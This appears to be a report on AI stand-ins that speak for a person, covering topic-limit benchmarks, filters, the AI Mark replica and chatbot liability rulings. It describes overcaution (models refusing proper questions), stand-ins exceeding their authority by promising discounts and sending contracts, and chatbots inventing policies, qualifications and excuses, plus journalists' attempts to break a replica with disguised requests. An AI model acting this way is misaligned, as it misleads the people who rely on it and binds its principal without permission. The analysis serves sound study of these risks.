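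Keller's callers would ask many questions like the one about beaches. A manager might open with "How was the holiday?" and then ask whether she can offer a candidate €70,000, whether Tom is leaving, and whether cancelling Lisbon means job cuts. These are all ordinary questions at work. A stand-in that refuses small talk will sound nothing like Keller, and one that won't discuss pay can't help a manager hire anyone. But while the holiday is nearly harmless, pay and Tom's plans are among the subjects Keller would least want software to speak about for her.

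Benchmarks tend to leave out borderline questions. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) had three people check every question that the test assistants were supposed to answer, and kept only those that all three considered on topic. That makes the scores easy to interpret, but it also removes the cases on which reasonable people disagree. Restricting a stand-in to work topics also makes less sense for a very broad role, such as chief executive.

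### Writing the limit into the prompt

The easiest way to enforce a limit is to put it in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Lei and colleagues tested this with 21 specialised assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments. Each system prompt described the assistant's job, listed what it could and couldn't discuss, supplied a polite refusal and gave examples. Each assistant received 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from a large collection of academic exam questions. The researchers then reworded the off-topic questions to look like the assistant's normal business.

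The table applies the English results to 1,000 hypothetical questions, 100 of them off topic. The last column shows how many of those 100 the model would answer if someone disguised them.

| Model | Proper questions refused (of 900) | Off-topic questions answered (of 100) | Answered when disguised (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 2 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 | 0 | 1 |
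| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30 | 1 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 317 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 92 | 22 |

The large models of 2025 handled undisguised questions well. The small ones were less dependable. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly everything, while GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer. Small models are attractive for a phone line because they are quick and cheap. The table is a poor guide to how often a current stand-in would accept an odd request from a caller, because all six models have successors and exam questions are easy to recognise as off topic.

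Making the instruction more forceful can lead a model to refuse questions it should answer. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each question that told the model to forget the text above and focus on its system prompt. This helped a little with GPT-5, which answered 27 disguised off-topic questions instead of 37 but refused 16 proper ones instead of 9. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered only 6 disguised questions instead of 63, but it refused 391 proper ones instead of 30. The effect of reasoning before answering was just as unpredictable. With reasoning, the share of undisguised off-topic questions refused fell from 97 to 38 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, but rose from 82 to almost 100 per cent for the 30-billion version. A builder therefore has to test the exact combination of model, settings and wording that callers will use.

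Limits also weaken during a conversation. Lei and colleagues ran an assistant for human-resources questions on Llama 3.3 70B, which at first refused 99.6 per cent of undisguised off-topic questions. After it had answered one disguised question, it refused only 53 per cent. Nearly all the models that Sreedhar and colleagues tested became easier to distract as conversations grew longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with rules that users set for a model during long simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent when the model had to follow several rules at once. A model may follow rules in a system prompt more reliably than rules from a user, but Keller's stand-in would certainly have several.

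A single question can also fall under more than one rule. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 real exchanges with organisations' chatbots. More than one rule applied in 47.6 per cent of them, and the chatbots were about three times as likely to get those wrong. To study the problem under controlled conditions, the researchers wrote rules for 30 invented companies and generated 900 questions that each involved at least two rules. In one, a customer with diabetes asks a bot about lunch options. The bot may describe products but not give personal medical advice, so it should describe the food and leave out the advice.

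Five of the models broke a rule on only 2 to 4 per cent of questions when each rule came up alone. When the same rules applied together, they made errors on 16 to 49 per cent. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, 16 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had 18 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 27. In most failures, the model either gave both the permitted and the forbidden parts or withheld both. Longer questions were barely harder than short ones, so length doesn't explain the results.

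These rates are higher than a builder should expect from ordinary callers, because Liu and colleagues designed the questions to be difficult. When they simply asked a model to write questions from a company's rules, the two models they used for this comparison failed on only 4 per cent. However, the automatic judge missed about 30 per cent of the errors that human reviewers found. The researchers also used the method on three deployed American city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. They put 30 questions to each, and the judge marked 44 of the 90 replies wrong.

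For example, a manager might ask Keller's stand-in, "Can I tell the team that Lisbon is off, and is Tom still moving there?" The company may have announced the cancellation but not Tom's plans. If the stand-in replies, "I can only talk about work," it answers neither part of the question.

### A separate filter

A builder can have a classifier, a program that only labels text, decide whether to refuse a question, instead of leaving that decision to the model playing Keller. The classifier receives the rules and the caller's question and estimates the probability that the question is off topic. If that probability is above a chosen threshold, the software refuses. Because the classifier doesn't play a role or converse with the caller, it should be less vulnerable to the pressures that make a stand-in agreeable.

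The software can check replies as well as questions. Checking replies can catch a dating profile no matter how the caller asked for it. But the software has to hold back at least part of the reply while it checks, so a caller on the phone hears silence.

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024), a study led by Singapore's Government Technology Agency, compared instructions with classifiers as ways to keep a model on topic. When GPT-4o mini had to refuse off-topic questions as part of its normal instructions, 85 per cent of its refusals were correct. When it worked only as a classifier, 95 per cent of the questions it flagged were off-topic, and it caught 99 per cent of all off-topic questions. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 99 per cent on both measures and took about 0.03 seconds per question, which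 is fast enough for a phone call.

These results somewhat overstate how well the filters would work in practice. GPT-4o generated the test questions in the same way as the questions used to train the small model. About half of the test questions were off topic, a much larger share than Keller's employees would ask. With that mix, a classifier that catches 99 per cent of off-topic questions and is right in 95 per cent of its refusals must be refusing about 5 per cent of proper questions. If only 100 of Keller's 1,000 questions are off topic, the same classifier refuses 99 of those and about 47 of the 900 proper ones, so nearly a third of its refusals are mistakes.

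Lowering the threshold catches more off-topic questions but also refuses more proper ones. Suppose one setting stops 90 per cent of off-topic questions and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of proper ones. Out of Keller's 1,000 questions, it lets 10 off-topic ones through and refuses 45 proper ones. A stricter setting that stops 99 per cent of off-topic questions and wrongly refuses 20 per cent of proper ones lets only 1 through but refuses 180.

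The stricter setting prevents nine off-topic answers at a price of 135 more wrongly refused questions. It is worth having only if an off-topic answer does more than 15 times as much harm as refusing a proper question. More generally, if s is the share of questions that are off topic and c is the harm of an off-topic answer divided by the harm of a wrong refusal, the stricter setting is better when

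c > (0.15 / 0.09) × (1 − s) / s.

The 0.15 is the extra share of proper questions the strict filter refuses, and the 0.09 is the extra share of off-topic questions it stops. For the strict filter to be worth using, c has to exceed 1.7 if half of all questions are off topic, and 165 if one in a hundred is. A strict filter can therefore make sense for a stand-in that strangers are trying to embarrass but be a nuisance in one that only employees use.

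A classifier that processes one question at a time also has trouble with follow-up questions. For example, "And what did she say about it?" could refer to a budget or a divorce. The builder can include earlier turns, but the classifier then has more text to process and more ways to misinterpret it.

### Answering from passages, or from a script

A builder can also have the stand-in answer only when retrieval finds a supporting passage in the personal record. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a similar system for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. A brief call to a language model first checks whether a message is on topic. If it is, the software searches the documentation. The system prompt instructs the answering model to state when the passages don't contain enough information and to direct the user to human support staff.

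Telling the model to answer only from retrieved passages suits a stand-in better than banning everything except work, because the limit then depends on whether Keller's documents can answer the question. However, the search can return passages even when none contains the answer, and the model then has to detect that the answer is missing. The model may also break the instruction to use only these passages, as some models did in Zhang's experiments. Even a model that follows it can repeat an outdated or confidential memo.

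The most restrictive method is to write the replies in advance. The software looks for set phrases in the question and plays the matching answer, without using a language model to compose anything. If Keller has approved every reply, the stand-in can't invent a fact or make a new promise, though she has to keep the replies up to date. The software can miss a question that is worded in an unexpected way. It may answer "My street light is broken" but find no match for "it's pitch dark outside my house." A speech-recognition error can also remove the phrase the software needs.

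### AI Mark

The British MP Mark Sewards tried both looser and tighter limits on the same AI stand-in. He became the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley in 2024 and received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months. Jeremy Smith, who runs the start-up Neural Voice in the constituency, suggested a replica of Sewards that could answer questions while his office was closed. Sewards agreed, partly to support a local business, and launched AI Mark in August 2025.

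According to Sewards in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, the base model was GPT-4o mini. Neural Voice gave it his positions, speeches and typical answers to casework (the individual problems that constituents bring to an MP), and connected it to speech software. Sewards spent about two hours recording his voice. Min, in *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot*, adds that the company used Sewards's social media profiles and past correspondence with constituents.

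Sewards was nervous that people would manipulate the replica into saying something horrific, so he and the company tested it extensively before the launch. They then sent it to journalists, who he knew would try to break it. PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP* describes an hour-long conversation with the replica on launch day. The replica said it would be a potato if it were a vegetable, matched each political party to a biscuit and gave Sewards the drag name "Mark my Words". It also offered relationship advice and wrote a haiku about Nigel Farage, the leader of the Reform party. Sewards later noted that the haiku had the wrong number of syllables.

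It also wrote a Tinder profile for Sewards, who has a wife and children, when the reporter asked for one based on his political views. The profile mentioned social justice, equality and places to eat in Leeds. Like the question about Miami's beaches, the request was close to a permitted subject, which may have made it harder to recognise as off topic.

When asked about Iraq, AI Mark said that Tony Blair's decision to go to war had divided Labour, damaged public trust and made the party more cautious about military action. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq. He told PoliticsHome that the replica was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had supplied. Many Labour MPs would agree with the answer, and a topic filter would have had no reason to block it, because Labour's record is a fair subject to raise with a Labour MP. But the answer gave Sewards a public position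 on the war that he had not taken himself.

At the same time, it turned down questions that people routinely ask politicians. Miller reports in *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself* that when The Washington Post asked which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents, it replied, "I don't have that information in my knowledge base." It wouldn't comment on Donald Trump or on Keir Starmer, then prime minister and leader of Sewards's own party, but it readily discussed Sewards's support for Leeds United football club. eWeek's *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP* reports that it also wouldn't discuss the death penalty or other MPs.

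Some of these refusals were probably deliberate. Sewards writes, without apparent regret, that journalists were disappointed when the stand-in wouldn't give opinions on opposition politicians or the prime minister. GPT-4o mini may have caused others, since it refused more than a third of proper questions in tests by Lei and colleagues. Nobody outside Neural Voice has the system prompt, so it is hard to tell which refusals were deliberate.

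After the PoliticsHome interview, Sewards promised to "tighten" the replica and confine it to specific local and national issues. People on social media kept testing it, some for hours. One person in Ukraine tried in long conversations to make it declare support for a repressive regime, but failed. Sewards found that the replica needed looser limits to have a useful conversation, but that loosening them even slightly made it more likely to write dating profiles on demand. After thousands of conversations, he had tightened the limits so much that it responded only to key phrases or sentences, and he admits it was by then hard to distinguish from a chatbot.

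His choice of a very strict filter makes sense given who was using the system. Most of the traffic came from social media, so the share of off-topic questions was presumably high, and one silly answer in an MP's voice could make national news. Constituents who asked about potholes, street lighting and housing did get some answers, but they had to use a system he had tightened against strangers. Sewards might have served them better with a separate, less restricted line for people who gave a local address.

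AI Mark didn't save Sewards any time. He read every transcript to make sure that he and his staff hadn't missed a question from a constituent. He had little choice, because the software can't identify which proper questions it has wrongly refused. With the stricter filter in the earlier example, 180 of the 279 refused questions would be proper, and someone would have to read all 279 to find them.

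GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and a current one would probably follow a list of permitted subjects much better. Sewards thinks the technology could work alongside a casework team after a lot of refinement. Even with a better model, he would have the same reason to read the transcripts unless he had good evidence that it rarely missed a constituent's question.

### Harm on permitted topics

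Suppose Keller has a perfect filter that stops all 100 off-topic questions and passes all 900 work questions. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier for gaps in her record, her stand-in answers 11.1 per cent of questions wrongly, so it would still give about 100 wrong answers about work.

AI Mark gave a false answer on a work topic when a reporter from the newspaper Metro questioned Sewards's support for cutting Universal Credit, a British welfare payment. The replica claimed that he opposed the cut, but Raconteur points out that he had voted for it. An MP's votes are a matter of public record and a proper subject for questions. A topic limit might have kept Evan Ratliff's phone agent from discussing his childhood with a therapist, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from inventing episode titles when a journalist asked about his podcast.

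Wrong answers on work topics are also more likely to do damage. Hardly anyone would believe that Sewards was looking for a date, and the reporter who obtained the profile was testing the replica. A constituent who hears that her MP opposed a benefit cut has good reason to believe it and may vote accordingly. An employee who hears from Keller's stand-in that the Lisbon office is opening may turn down another job.

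A stand-in can also reveal confidential information while staying on topic. Neural Voice built AI Mark partly from correspondence with constituents, and people write to their MP about illness, debt and trouble with their landlords. There is no report that AI Mark revealed any of this, and the company may have removed personal details. But if a stand-in can search such letters, a legitimate question about damp in council flats will bring up letters from tenants with damp flats, which may include the medical history of the asker's neighbour.

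Telling the model to share some details and withhold others is weak protection. When Liu and colleagues asked models questions that required this, GPT-5.5 got 13 per cent wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 26 per cent, though some of those errors were cases of withholding too much. A builder can avoid the problem by leaving confidential letters out of the record, or by letting the software search them only when Keller herself is asking.

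Limiting a stand-in to work topics doesn't stop it from making promises about work. Keller's stand-in told an employee that a March delivery date sounded great. That exchange was entirely about company business, so a topic limit couldn't have prevented it. Keller needs a rule about what the stand-in may agree to.

### What a limit is good for

With a topic restriction, a stand-in says fewer strange things in someone's voice. This matters most for public figures, whose replicas attract people looking for something to post. If a ban on sexual conversation holds, it protects a performer from one of the worst uses of her likeness, even if the replica still gets her tour dates wrong. A restriction also makes the stand-in less useful to strangers as a free general chatbot that the owner pays for.

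Limiting the topics also makes testing more manageable, because nobody can check a stand-in on everything a caller might bring up. If Keller permits 20 subjects, her staff can write 50 questions on each, including awkward ones that combine two subjects, and she can review the stand-in's answers. Her staff should write the questions themselves or take them from real calls, since the experiments by NVIDIA and by Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write easy test questions.

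A limit can even reduce fabrication if Keller bases it on what her record covers. In the earlier example, her record lacks answers to 270 of the 900 proper questions. Suppose she restricts the stand-in to subjects she has documented well, and the software passes 200 of those 270 questions to her. The model then answers 700 questions, including 70 that the record doesn't cover. With the other assumptions unchanged, wrong answers fall from about 100 to about 40. This is a best case, because it assumes that the restriction doesn't exclude any questions the record does cover.

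The stand-in needs somewhere to send the 200 questions, and a refusal does much less harm if it comes with a way to reach the person. Sewards described AI Mark to PoliticsHome as a more useful voicemail service, which would never be able to handle complex cases and so still took a message. PC Gamer later mocked it as an expensive email inbox because it mostly passed questions and complaints to his team, but that was closer to its intended use than the mockery suggests. Keller's stand-in could similarly answer from her documents on the subjects she has listed, exchange a sentence or two about the holiday, and take a message about Tom.

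## When a stand-in's words bind the person

A customer phones Maria Keller's stand-in and asks whether her company ever gives discounts on three-year contracts. The stand-in replies that the company has given up to 10 per cent. The customer says he has been with the company for nine years and surely deserves the same. "I'd say so," the stand-in answers. "So we'll get the 10 per cent?" he asks, and the stand-in says, "Yes, of course." If it has access to email, it then sends him an amended contract.

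In less than a minute, the stand-in has given him information, expressed a view, promised a discount and sent a contract. The information only has to be true, and the view only has to be Keller's. The promise needs her permission, even if the rest of the call was accurate. Keller might think he deserves the discount but refuse to give it, because she would then have to offer it to everyone. Sending the contract also needs her permission, and is harder to undo than the promise.

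It is easy to miss when a stand-in goes from giving a view to making a promise, because the change requires no tools and few new words. "I'd say so" was an answer about what the customer deserved, but someone hoping for a discount could take it as agreement to give one.

Wrong information can also cost money even when nobody has promised anything. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that a chatbot with no power to waive a fee can still mislead a customer who relies on its answer. The messages a chatbot receives matter too. If the customer tells Keller's stand-in that he is cancelling, and it expresses regret but forwards nothing, his notice may count from that day even though her staff never saw it.

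### Actual and apparent authority

In agency law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told him he may do. He has apparent authority to do something when the principal's own conduct leads a reasonable outsider to believe he may do it.

Suppose a car dealer tells a new salesman never to go below the list price, but the salesman sells a car at 5 per cent off. The buyer didn't know about the instruction, and car salesmen often agree to small discounts, so the dealer probably has to honour the price, though he can discipline the salesman.

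The line "Never offer discounts" in a system prompt is the same kind of private instruction. It limits what Keller has allowed the system to do, but the customer can't see it. He can see that Keller gave the system her name and voice and invited people to call it, and chief executives can usually approve a discount.

Apparent authority ends when it is no longer reasonable to believe that the agent has authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a case, known from a social media post, in which a British shop's chatbot gave a customer an 80 per cent discount. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the discount code was not valid. A customer has good reason to suspect a mistake when offered 80 per cent off, but much less reason when offered 10 per cent off a three-year contract.

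Software can't be an agent in the strict legal sense because it is not a legal person. In *Artificial acceptance*, the British law firm Cripps prefers to call an AI system an instrument through which its user acts, and concludes that the user is bound by terms the system accepts. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) reaches a similar result by analogy with apparent authority. It argues that the more a company presents a chatbot as an official way to deal with it, the more likely the chatbot can bind the company. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of slides on AI agents, cites the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human was aware of it.

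Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, since a company is bound when its human agent signs a contract in its name. The comparison works well for the customer's side of the deal but less well for Keller's, because a human agent who exceeds his authority can be made to pay for some of the damage. Software has no money, so either the customer or somebody on Keller's side has to bear the whole loss.

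A chief executive who agrees to a discount acts as her company's agent, so her promise normally binds the company rather than her personally. A self-employed consultant without a company would personally owe a free session that her stand-in promised.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the date of his ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay. One of its representatives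 later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal member wrote that this amounted to claiming the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", a phrase commentators often attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

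He then found that the case met each element of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, the chatbot's statement was wrong, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt's reliance on the statement was reasonable because nothing indicated to customers that one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. Moffatt also lost money, because he would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would pay full fare. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

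The decision rests on carelessness, reliance and loss, and doesn't hold that the chatbot made a contract. That is narrower than the rule Vonk (2026) draws from it in *When your agent promises something that is not true*, which is that whatever your agent says, you said. The difference could matter a great deal to Keller. If her stand-in's promise of 10 per cent off a €200,000 contract is binding, she owes the customer €20,000. If it is only a careless misstatement, the customer has to show what he lost by believing it. That might be €10,000 if he turned down a rival's offer of €190,000, or nothing if he would have signed anyway.

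Air Canada also tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked. It also isn't really a case about language models, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT existed and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked.

Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a similar problem with a language model. In April 2025, some of its users found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was a bot and had made up the policy. Several users announced that they were cancelling before Michael Truell, a co-founder, publicly corrected the error and apologised. Cursor then began labelling AI replies from its support address. The email contained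 no promise to customers, so they had little to sue over, but the company lost some of them because of the false policy.

Both bots spoke for companies. The tribunal's reasoning about reliance also applies easily to a named individual, since a caller has at least as much reason to believe a system that a chief executive presents as her own voice. The duty of care is less certain to apply, because it came from the relationship between a business and its customer. Keller's company has that relationship with its clients, but an MP doesn't have it with a constituent, nor does a podcaster with a listener who pays nothing.

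No court appears to have decided whether a declared AI copy of a particular person has apparent authority to act for that person. Whether the discount binds Keller would depend on that question. She could argue that everyone knows a copy is not the original. The customer could reply that she set it up so that people would treat it as her.

### Rulings from 2026

A German judgment comes closest to a dispute over a named person. Two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on its website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were, though neither had completed any specialist training, and when asked more questions it gave them two more specialist titles that don't exist.

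The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify over its chatbot's answers, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association in May 2026. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers. The judges replied that the company had put the chatbot into operation and could control what it said. After the association complained, Aesthetify had added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The judges took these changes as proof of control and reasoned that, since they had been easy, the company could have made them before the launch.

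Aesthetify also said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, none of which contained the false titles. Neither defense succeeded, because German law made the company responsible for its contractor and the chatbot had invented qualifications despite being trained only on those texts. The judges also rejected the argument that people know chatbots make mistakes. They said that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

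DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as responsible, but the judgment is against their company. It still affects them personally, because if Aesthetify culpably repeats the claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 or detention, which its managing directors would serve. The court left open whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the answer with leading questions, as journalists did with the replica of the MP Mark Sewards. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

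The Regional Court of Munich ruled the same way in a case about Google's AI-generated search summaries. It treated false claims about two publishers in the summaries as Google's own words and temporarily barred Google from spreading them, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in a case about a chatbot's promise. In June 2025, a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions page, it admitted the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

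The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the developer, according to the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, 2026). An AI system has no legal personality and can't act as anyone's messenger, agent or representative. The developer had not used the model to communicate its intentions. Social convention and commercial practice did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. The developer had also never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. Sixth Tone's English account adds that the developer hadn't authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf. The misinformation claim also failed, because the developer had displayed prominent warnings and taken the usual technical precautions, and the man could not prove any loss.

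Only the first of those reasons would clearly protect Keller. She set up her stand-in to communicate what she thinks and intends, and she told customers to call it. A promise about her own company's prices is also far more believable than a chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan. The Hangzhou ruling therefore helps the developer of the base model much more than it helps the person the stand-in speaks for.

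As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US decision like Moffatt or Hamm. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on a related question, lifting an order that had kept the AI shopping assistant in Perplexity's browser off Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the judges' view that it was "the user who ‘accessed’ Amazon’s computers". They also said that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

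The case was at an early stage and concerned computer-access laws, not contracts. Still, it would be odd for a court to treat a user as the one who entered the shop but someone else as the buyer.

California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars one defence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that the law still allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Keller could not argue that her stand-in acted on its own, but she could argue that nobody would have foreseen the promise or that the customer should have checked. The customer would still have to prove his case, because the law does not create a new claim.

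English courts have their own rules on careless statements. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that they will reason much as the Canadian tribunal did, although the tribunal's decision doesn't bind them. The unresolved questions it lists are how much oversight is reasonable, which disclaimers work, and who is responsible when an outside supplier is involved.

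### Telling the caller

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. It also requires anyone who deploys a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes audio that resembles a real person and would falsely seem authentic, even if that person consented. A stand-in that talks to Keller's customer in a good copy of Keller's voice therefore probably falls under both rules, and a text-only one under the first.

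The duty to inform people has applied since 2 August 2026, as Vonk notes, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. The German fair-trading association Wettbewerbszentrale (2026) gives the same starting date in its guide to AI-generated content.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which 3,552 people played economic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Those who knew they were playing against a language model were less trusting, less fair and less cooperative than those who played against a human. A stand-in that discloses that it is an AI may therefore get Keller a worse deal, which gives its builder a reason to make the disclosure as inconspicuous as the law permits.

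The customer also can't tell what the AI may agree to just from knowing that it's an AI. If he is told "You're speaking to Maria's AI," he could still assume that Maria lets it give discounts, and Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell him otherwise.

Another Californian rule will require businesses, from 1 January 2027, to try to connect customers using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule is for customer service, and it is unclear whether it would cover a chief executive's hotline.

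### Agents that trade and choose

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence on how well AI agents bargain for individuals. In December 2025 the company set up a week-long marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how. Each employee's answers became the system prompt for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the office's chat software without consulting anyone. The employees had agreed beforehand to hand over the goods their agents sold.

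The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants' fairness ratings averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers who work for the company that makes the model, and they were trading cheap things with colleagues, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about anyone else.

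In a hidden part of the experiment, Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, represented everyone in two runs, including the one that counted. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the price. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

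People didn't notice. They rated both models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed runs preferred their results with Haiku. Agency law can't solve this problem, because a poor bargain is as binding as a good one. If Keller has a small model negotiate her office lease to save money, she may never learn how much the worse terms cost her.

Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. Some participants asked their agents to bargain hard and others asked them to be kind. After accounting for the hard bargainers' higher asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, though with so few people it could have missed a modest effect. The agents did follow instructions about style. One negotiated throughout as a cowboy down on his luck, at its owner's request.

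The agents also made the kinds of mistake that stand-ins make elsewhere. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another successfully arranged for a colleague to spend a day with somebody's dog, but while doing so it apologised for its slow reply and blamed a house move that it had made up. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet.

An agent that only has to rank options has fewer opportunities for such inventions. Hoshino and colleagues compared free negotiation between AI agents with matching mechanisms, which are fixed procedures for deciding who gets whom or what. They framed the task as hiring, high-school admissions or nursery places. In the best-known procedure, deferred acceptance, each candidate's agent submits a ranking of employers, and each employer's agent submits a ranking of candidates. Each candidate applies to their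 first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. An employer can replace its provisional choice if it ranks a later applicant higher, and the matches become final when the rejections stop.

The result is stable, meaning that no candidate and employer would both rather have each other than the match they received. It is also strategy-proof for the candidates, so none of them can do better by submitting a false ranking. People often fail to see this and misreport their preferences.

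The mechanisms generally produced more stable and more efficient outcomes than free negotiation. The AI agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects in comparable experiments. Theory only partly predicted when the agents would be truthful. Top trading cycles, a strategy-proof procedure, did not always produce more honest rankings than a variant of deferred acceptance that isn't strategy-proof.

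Submitting a ranking suits a stand-in because the person it represents can check the ranking first, whereas nobody can check a negotiation before it happens. But even an honest report will be wrong if the preferences the agent was given are wrong. If the stand-in guesses Keller's ranking of candidates from her old emails and gets it wrong, the procedure may match her with the wrong candidate.

### Limits that hold

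A script is the tightest limit on a stand-in's authority. When a bank's chief executive had a clone read his opening remarks to investors, the clone could not promise them anything new, because every word was written beforehand. But a script can't answer questions, and it still commits the person who approved it, just as if he had read it aloud.

Read-only access lets a stand-in look things up without changing them. Keller's stand-in could see her calendar and price list but not book a meeting or send a contract, so somebody on her staff would have to do those things by hand. This prevents unauthorised acts but not promises, which a stand-in can make without any access. The Tavus replica, for example, claimed to be checking a calendar that it couldn't open.

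A spending cap allows the stand-in to act and limits the damage. A limit of €500 per purchase is not enough, because 40 purchases could still cost €20,000, so Keller also needs a limit on the total. The payment system should enforce both, since a model may not follow a limit in its prompt. In Anthropic's market, the $100 budget limited the cost of the second snowboard but didn't prevent the mistake. It didn't apply to the day with the dog, which was free. A cap on payments also wouldn't catch Keller's discount, because 10 per cent off a €200,000 contract costs her €20,000 without any money leaving her account.

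Approval before sending covers all of these cases, as long as the stand-in has no other way to commit her. Its price is Keller's time. Checking a message is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c,

where p is the chance that the message contains a wrong commitment, r the chance that she notices it, L the loss if it goes out, and c the cost of reading it. Suppose 2 per cent of drafts about contracts contain a wrong commitment, she catches four in five, and each would cost €400. Reading a draft then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 400 = €6.40 on average. If it takes a minute of her time at €120 an hour, it costs €2, so she should read it. For lunch invitations, where a mistake might cost €20, reading saves 32 cents, and she should let them go.

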